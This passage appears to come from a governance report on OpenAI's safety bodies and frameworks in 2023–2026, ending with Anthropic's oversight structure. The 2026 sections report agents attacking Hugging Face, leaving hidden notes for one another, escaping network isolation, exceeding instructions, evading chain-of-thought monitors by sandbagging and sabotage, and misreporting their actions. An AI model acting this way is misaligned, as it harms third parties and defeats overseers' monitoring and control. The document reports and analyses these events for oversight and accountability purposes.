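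| Emergency drills | at least yearly, as a recommendation | deprioritized |
| Condition for release | risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk |

The most important change is probably in how directors get information. Under the 2023 version, they were to get the documents they needed "without needing to proactively ask". Under the 2025 version, they can still demand any report, but they first have to know there is something to ask about. Between the two versions, OpenAI created the SSC, a small committee that can follow up on such matters more easily than a full board can. OpenAI may also still send directors regular reports, even though the 2025 version doesn't promise them.

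The new condition for release weakens the policy less than it seems to, because the 2023 version also allowed OpenAI to release a model with dangerous capabilities if safeguards lowered its risk score. Staff were to measure this by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach OpenAI now calls flawed. A model that refuses every dangerous request will score low on such a test, even if a user who gets around the refusals could obtain all the help they want. Testing the safeguards themselves makes more sense, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize", so the SAG and leadership have to judge what is sufficient.

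OpenAI lowered its Critical threshold for cybersecurity between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, a model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" to count as Critical. By 2025, being able to do so in many hardened critical systems was enough. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it mainly through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

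The 2023 version also assigned the tests and monthly reports to a dedicated Preparedness team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Whether it does matters because the SAG can only judge the evidence that others prepare for it.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced a revision after preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might already have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) points out that most of the framework dates from 2023.

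OpenAI's latest description of its safety process covers more activities than before but is less definite about who reviews them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, while the 2025 framework had the SAG review every release within its scope.

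### When a competitor releases a riskier model

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, repeats these conditions.

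The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. They also inconvenience legitimate users and may drive them to a less careful company.

However, OpenAI could stay more protective than a competitor while becoming much less protective than before. Suppose a competitor's safeguards fail 5% of the time and OpenAI's fail 1% (these numbers are invented). OpenAI could let its failure rate rise to 4% and still be more careful than the competitor. This makes no difference if attackers only use the competitor's model. But if they try both, and the safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one model helps them rises from about 6% to about 9%. The condition on overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI estimates that risk itself.

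OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. Whenever the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A competitor's careless release could therefore make the SAG more willing to recommend releasing an OpenAI model. The requirement to acknowledge a change publicly doesn't clearly apply to such a judgment.

### Altman's removal and return

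The last step in the framework depends on directors who can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had very strong formal powers in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the announcement.

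Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the authority to fire Sam Altman, but almost everyone whose support they needed opposed it. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Greg Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed. Investors had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees could expect to lose the proceeds of that sale if the company fell apart, so they had a financial reason to sign as well as loyalty to Altman.

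The directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days. They then agreed to Altman's return, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Toner gave the dismissed directors' side in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied. She said he had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told them that he owned its startup fund, and that they had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. In October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of his material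 came from Murati.

The new directors hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. OpenAI did not publish the full report, but according to the summary it released in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its authority and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman regained his seat on the board. Taylor and Summers later defended him over ChatGPT too, pointing out that the underlying model had already been available for months.

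The two accounts can be reconciled. The directors may not have been worried about any particular product, but under the framework they review decisions using information from management. They could not do that job if they could not trust what Altman told them about safety reviews, so the breakdown in trust was also a safety problem.

The directors weakened their position by not explaining their decision. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some of them, though probably not most, given how much money was at stake. The directors also had no permanent successor ready, which made their decision look more reckless.

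The crisis is an imperfect test of the board's power to reverse a release, because a reversal would hurt staff much less than losing their chief executive and a share sale. Most of them would presumably have accepted a few weeks' delay. But if Altman had refused to obey, the directors' last resort would have been to dismiss him, and they could no longer expect that to succeed.

### The Safety and Security Committee

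OpenAI set up the first SSC in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and other safety researchers left and the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling future AI systems. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024) reports that directors Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the committee. Its members also included senior employees such as the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight (Carrier Management, 2024). The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety practices and make recommendations to the full board. It would also consult outsiders such as Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency.

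Altman's membership made some sense for this first task, because a plan for new safety practices needs the support of the executives who will carry it out. But he would have had a serious conflict of interest on a body that reviewed releases, because he would have been reviewing his own decisions.

After the SSC's 90-day review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Altman was no longer on the committee, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and retired general Paul Nakasone, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

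The new SSC would oversee the safety evaluations for major releases and could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. OpenAI (2025) told governments in February that the committee was performing this oversight. At this stage, however, the committee's power came only from the board of directors, which could change its remit or members without asking anyone outside OpenAI.

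No employee sat on the SSC, so it was more independent of management than the SAG. But D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone were also responsible for OpenAI's wider strategy as members of the full board, which made the committee less independent of the company's commercial interests. The committee also had to judge technical evidence that OpenAI's staff had prepared, and Kolter was its only AI researcher.

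Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He also stressed that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify.

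### The conditions of October 2025

The SSC got a firmer legal basis when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's commercial arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which kept about 26% of OpenAI Group and the power to appoint and remove its directors.

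The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have sued to stop OpenAI's recapitalization plan. Both negotiated conditions instead. Delaware's Kathy Jennings set them out in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta did so in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office (2025), in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, described an investigation that lasted a year and a half, and concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

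Under the first of the main safety conditions, the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation and oversees safety and security in how OpenAI and the companies it controls develop and deploy models. The committee can require OpenAI to take measures to reduce risk, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board of directors but not on OpenAI Group's. The chair may attend the Group's board meetings as an observer and receives the safety information its directors get. Within a year, the Foundation also had to have at least one more director who did not serve on the Group's board. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano attends the Group's board only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment may have been meant to meet this condition.

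The third condition is that on safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people it affects. Under this condition, a director cannot justify an unsafe release by pointing to the money shareholders would lose from a delay.

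Unlike most ethics boards, the SSC isn't bound by the company's own test and can halt even a release that meets the thresholds. It can do so without convincing the chief executive or finding a breach of the framework, but it needs enough information to know when to step in.

The conditions are less explicit about the SSC's powers before a release. The SSC oversees development, and "measures to reduce risk" could well include pausing a training run, but halting a release is the only kind of stoppage the conditions spell out. This gap became more important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing.

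It is also hard for directors to consider money on some questions and ignore it on others. Most of the Foundation's directors sat on both boards when the conditions took effect. A director might approve a risky release for commercial reasons while sincerely believing that it serves the mission, because OpenAI needs revenue to stay at the frontier. The condition changes which arguments directors can openly make, but it probably does less to change how they weigh uncertain evidence.

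California Attorney General Rob Bonta can enforce the conditions from outside the company. In November 2026 he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. Bonta could have used those laws against a company that had never agreed to any conditions, so the case is better evidence of his willingness to sue OpenAI than of the conditions' legal force.

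### Exit agreements and the Raising Concerns Policy

Neither the SSC nor an attorney general can act on a breach that nobody reports. Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. In May that year, Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

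Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. He may have signed them without reading that part, but former employees could not have known that OpenAI would never take back their shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

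In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. Reporting channels include managers, the legal department and an anonymous hotline. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that confidentiality agreements don't prevent employees from reporting to government agencies. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, any employee may also use these channels to report a possible violation of the framework. OpenAI promises to investigate, and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report is substantiated.

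The framework doesn't specify who investigates reports, or require OpenAI to pass serious ones to the SSC. These gaps would matter most if a report was about the chief executive. The framework's decision-making rules are also fairly hard for the chief executive to violate. For example, they permit leadership to approve a release without consulting the SAG, which an employee who discovered it might regard as an obvious breach.

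### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than the Preparedness Framework sets.

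The new policy describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI may learn of an incident from its automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". Response teams then contain the problem and look for its root cause. OpenAI also checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities, and may write a retrospective on the lessons learned.

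This is more than Google's framework offers for accidents, but the published description doesn't mention the SAG or the SSC. The plan itself may require staff to inform them of incidents above a certain severity. If it doesn't, the SSC could learn of an incident only after management has decided how to respond. The plan also isn't designed for every breach of policy. If a team skipped a required test and nothing went wrong, there might be no incident to report. For the European code, OpenAI promises a remediation plan if it finds that it has not complied, but names no one outside management who must approve it.

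OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for following the code there. Its board oversees severe risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the framework and present important ones to the Irish directors and the SSC. OpenAI publishes these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The Irish directors could become a useful additional check, because their company would have to answer to European regulators. But the framework doesn't explicitly give them the power to block a release in Europe. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI decides on releases, and that process ends with the directors in the United States. Unless the Irish directors have their own technical staff, they probably also depend on the test results and risk estimates that OpenAI's employees prepare for the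 SAG.

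## How OpenAI's safety bodies acted in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI paused training at least twice, released its first model at a Critical threshold and then withheld an updated version. It gave technical reasons for these decisions but published very little about what the SAG or the SSC did. Some press reports say the SSC makes the final decision on releases, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says leadership does.

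### A disputed release in February

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own framework with the release, and therefore of violating California's AI safety law. OpenAI replied that it believed it had complied and blamed ambiguous wording in the framework. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework, so it was in a good position to clarify any ambiguity before the release.

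### The response to the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. California later alleged in a complaint that about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also hacked four services that OpenAI had not named.

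Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

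OpenAI presented these pauses as the company's decision, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained them to reporters. The announcement of 18 August does not mention the SAG or the SSC. Under the framework, the SAG may have had no formal reason to act before the attack. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High rather than Critical, and a High model needs adequate safeguards only before release, so testing one internally did not clearly require the SAG's approval.

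OpenAI's first failure was not detecting the danger, which meant the SAG could not review it. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. According to Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Forlini adds that the agents had left each other notes for months on a message board that employees didn't know about.

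OpenAI's new procedure for such cases bypasses both bodies. Automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This seems sensible, because no committee of directors could meet in half an hour and the default is to stop. The monitoring is expensive, adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

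Forlini calls the August pause the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety. The company had already taken a smaller step of this kind when it suspended employees' access to a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the model failed in ways that the tests before its internal use had missed. OpenAI used the failures to write new tests.

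### The August finding on Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests run over the previous few days. The SAG normally decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It may well have done so here, but in the announcement OpenAI attributes the conclusion only to "us".

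To its credit, OpenAI acted before it was certain. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to all of the model's tool use. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

This was less than the full halt OpenAI had promised for any Critical model whose safeguards it had not yet specified. By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the new standard and was going ahead, while "a significant number" of other workloads remained paused. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra.

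Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on when Astra became a Critical model. Forlini wrote in August that the company had already determined that it was one, but OpenAI itself said only that Astra "may" have reached the threshold. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and judged its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so officially it never had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. The timing could be innocent, since the company needed a few weeks to run more tests and had taken precautions in the meantime. But whoever decides when "cannot rule out" becomes "meets" also decides when the duty to halt begins. It would be better for an independent body to make that decision than the people waiting to resume training.

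### The designation and release of Astra

The framework rates a model Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence behind the designation. Astra scored 100% on a public test of developing exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also turned unknown flaws into working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

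The decision to release Astra depended on its safeguards. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Separate classifiers also screen requests, so the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse doesn't show that the safeguards failed. But the framework sets no maximum failure rate, so the SAG had no limit to compare that figure with.

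OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The company warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a significant weakness, which it disclosed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI pointed out that these tests were mostly artificial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. A reviewer could reasonably have approved the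 release on that basis, though another might have wanted to wait because monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on.

Six days later, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the new text, it explains how the simulation based on the July evaluation relates to the model's training, and warns that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. The people who approved the release may already have known this, but the public learned of it only after the model was available.

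Neither the announcement of 1 September nor the safety overview mentions the SAG or the SSC. It is therefore unclear from these documents whether leadership followed the SAG's recommendation, overruled it or went ahead without one. The framework permits all three.

### The framework update that did not come first

As of 18 August 2026, OpenAI had not yet made the update it had expected to make before any model reached a Critical level. Two weeks later, the company assessed Astra against the existing thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, mentions that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In early November, the latest entries on *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety posts, included no new version.

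OpenAI therefore appears not to have published an updated framework before it released Astra, or for at least two months afterwards. This is probably not a violation of the framework, because an expectation is weaker than a promise. But OpenAI released its first Critical model under rules written before it had worked out what safeguards such a model needed.

OpenAI specified those safeguards in blog posts instead. The posts don't make anyone outside management responsible for approving the safeguards or checking that they remain in place. Securing the computers before rewriting the policy makes sense in a crisis, and the safeguards matter more than the document that lists them, but OpenAI could have amended only the framework's Critical section, which would have taken less time than a full revision. The formal powers of the SAG and the SSC seem unchanged.

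In the 28 September post, OpenAI argued that it should require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though the company called that an aspiration. By November it was describing safety cases as one of its new processes. If OpenAI makes them a condition of further training, a reviewer could object months before a model is ready for release.

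### The September pause

On 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, the company urgently stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a total of 11 days. This happened less than a month after OpenAI restarted its large training run under new security requirements.

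The Associated Press gave a different reason at the time. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reported that the pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI may have had both problems in mind, since the escape happened only days before that disclosure. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

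The pause came faster than the summer response, but the decision again came from the company as a whole. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, without the research project's cooperation. The SSC can now be more confident that a stop order would take effect quickly, if it learns about the problem in time to give one.

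### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its newest model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explains in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

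This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of a safety judgment stopping a release. OpenAI held the new version back because it did not behave well enough. No new capability threshold was involved, since OpenAI had already released a Critical model. According to Beaumont, OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns that led to the delay. OpenAI didn't publish the standard in measurable form, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly the model failed or whether the company would apply the same standard again.

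The decision also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while Altman was publicly supporting slower development, so a delay helped OpenAI's public position. The concerns may still have been sincere, but the decision is weaker evidence of what the company would do when caution brought no such benefit.

OpenAI kept launching products based on GPT-6 Astra after releasing the model. On 29 September it added information to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

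### Who had the final say

The framework describes what happened in 2026 more accurately than the press reports that give the SSC the final say. Executives explained the decisions, and OpenAI has not announced that the SSC ordered a halt or that the directors reversed a leadership decision. The SSC can stop a release, but no release is known to have waited for its approval.

The SSC may still have had influence. An executive who expects the committee to stop a model may withhold it first, and the committee could have raised concerns in private. OpenAI wrote in November that the SSC oversees its determinations about safeguards, but gave no example. To show that the committee had changed a decision, OpenAI would have to publish a case in which leadership wanted to proceed and the SSC objected. The same is true of the SAG, whose recommendations on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra would be especially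 informative.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the disputed disbanding of the preparedness team, whose tests the SAG relies on. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI gave the team's work to senior staff on existing teams and called the change streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

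Much of this dispute is about what counts as a team. Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject. This could improve the work, because experts on viruses and hacking need different tests. It could also mean that nobody except Jain regularly looks at the risks together. An agent that escapes a test environment might be both a cybersecurity problem and a self-improvement problem, and a divided team could more easily overlook one of them.

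### Christiano's reasons for joining the SSC

On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, Christiano published a statement on joining the SSC. In it he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stressed that the numbers were his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

Christiano argues that AI may soon be able to do AI research without human help, so that each improvement in training would also produce better researchers. He thinks six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. He also argues that reinforcement learning, which trains agents to get as much reward as they can, might lead them to resist control, seek power or hide their actions. He wrote that recent incidents made this danger more than theoretical. He believes acceptable safety would eventually require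 international coordination, but that a single company can still help by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence and slowing down where necessary.

A member of the committee that can halt releases had thus said publicly that current progress might lead to disaster within a few years. The other members don't necessarily agree with him, although he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously they took these issues. His expertise means the SSC no longer depends on Kolter alone to judge management's technical claims. He was on the committee for the September pause and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, but neither he nor OpenAI has attributed those decisions to his arrival.

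### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, addressing all three bodies as responsible for overseeing safety at the company. The council has no role in the framework's procedure for releases.

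The researchers had worked on several of the problems described above. Korbak had investigated why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and he was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. Balesni had worked on alignment tests and taken part in the Hugging Face investigation.

The letter does not quote OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so the company's case can only be inferred from what the three deny. They denied leaking information to The Information, a technology publication, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni maintained that their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs. According to the letter, the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed while it was under way, and Balesni kept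 his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang wrote that she had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three had also heard rumours about a shared memo from the board of directors, but said that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them.

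OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling who sees its unreleased designs, and it might describe these events quite differently. But the researchers' broader complaint doesn't depend on the details. They argued that if the company dismissed people for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, remaining employees could not know what was allowed, and some would stop discussing risks with outsiders or each other. The SAG and the SSC would then get less information too.

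They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations.

The SSC was the most suitable of the three recipients, because directors can demand documents from management. The SAG was less suitable, because it would have had to investigate the leaders who appoint its members. None of the three bodies seems to have replied publicly.

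### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge on outside assessors

Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The three researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but it did not.

Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors will have access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

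The assessors' access to employees is much narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

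OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

OpenAI has partly kept the pledge. The assessors get more access than most outsiders have had, but unlike employees, they need the company's involvement to talk to staff. Zvi also welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. If the SSC received the assessors' full findings before any redactions, it would have evidence not prepared by management.

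### Incidents that OpenAI did not disclose

In early September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed the incident. California's lawsuit suggests that OpenAI left other incidents undisclosed too. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to state investigators that agents had slipped out of its control in tests more than 80 times. It had told the public about only 27 of these cases.

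Many of these incidents may have been minor, and a company does not have to announce every failed test. But the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. In a filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that since the attack it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address such behaviour.

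It is unclear how many of the 80 incidents the SSC knew about. If management reported all of them, the committee had ample warning, and its members could be asked why they did not intervene earlier. If management reported only the 27, the committee knew no more than what the press had reported. Bonta's complaint names both the commercial company and the OpenAI Foundation, to which the SSC belongs, as defendants, so the case could bring the committee's records into court.

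## Anthropic's scaling officer, trustees and outside reviewers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides its safety oversight between executives and outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether models are safe enough to develop and release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors, and the directors can replace the chief executive.

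### Who approves what

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the main document is a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers every model Anthropic has released, and any internal model that significantly raises the risk of sabotage by AI or of AI automating its own development. Anthropic can release models between reports, but it publishes a separate analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.

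Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO, who approve the report and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the trust.

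Anthropic's directors therefore see staff objections without having to ask for them, which OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee for its directors. But Anthropic's directors see the objections only after the executives have decided, so they would have to overturn that decision to stop a plan.

The trust has a veto in one situation. Anthropic may argue that a model is acceptable because competitors' models already pose much the same risk. If this argument plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, the directors and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The rule covers the decisions where competitive pressure is probably strongest. However, the RSO interprets the policy, and presumably decides whether the argument played a major role.

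| Decision | Who drafts or proposes | Who approves | Role of the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | internal experts | chief executive and RSO | receives it afterwards |
| Risk Report that leans on comparison with competitors | internal experts | board of directors and trust, as well as the executives | can refuse |
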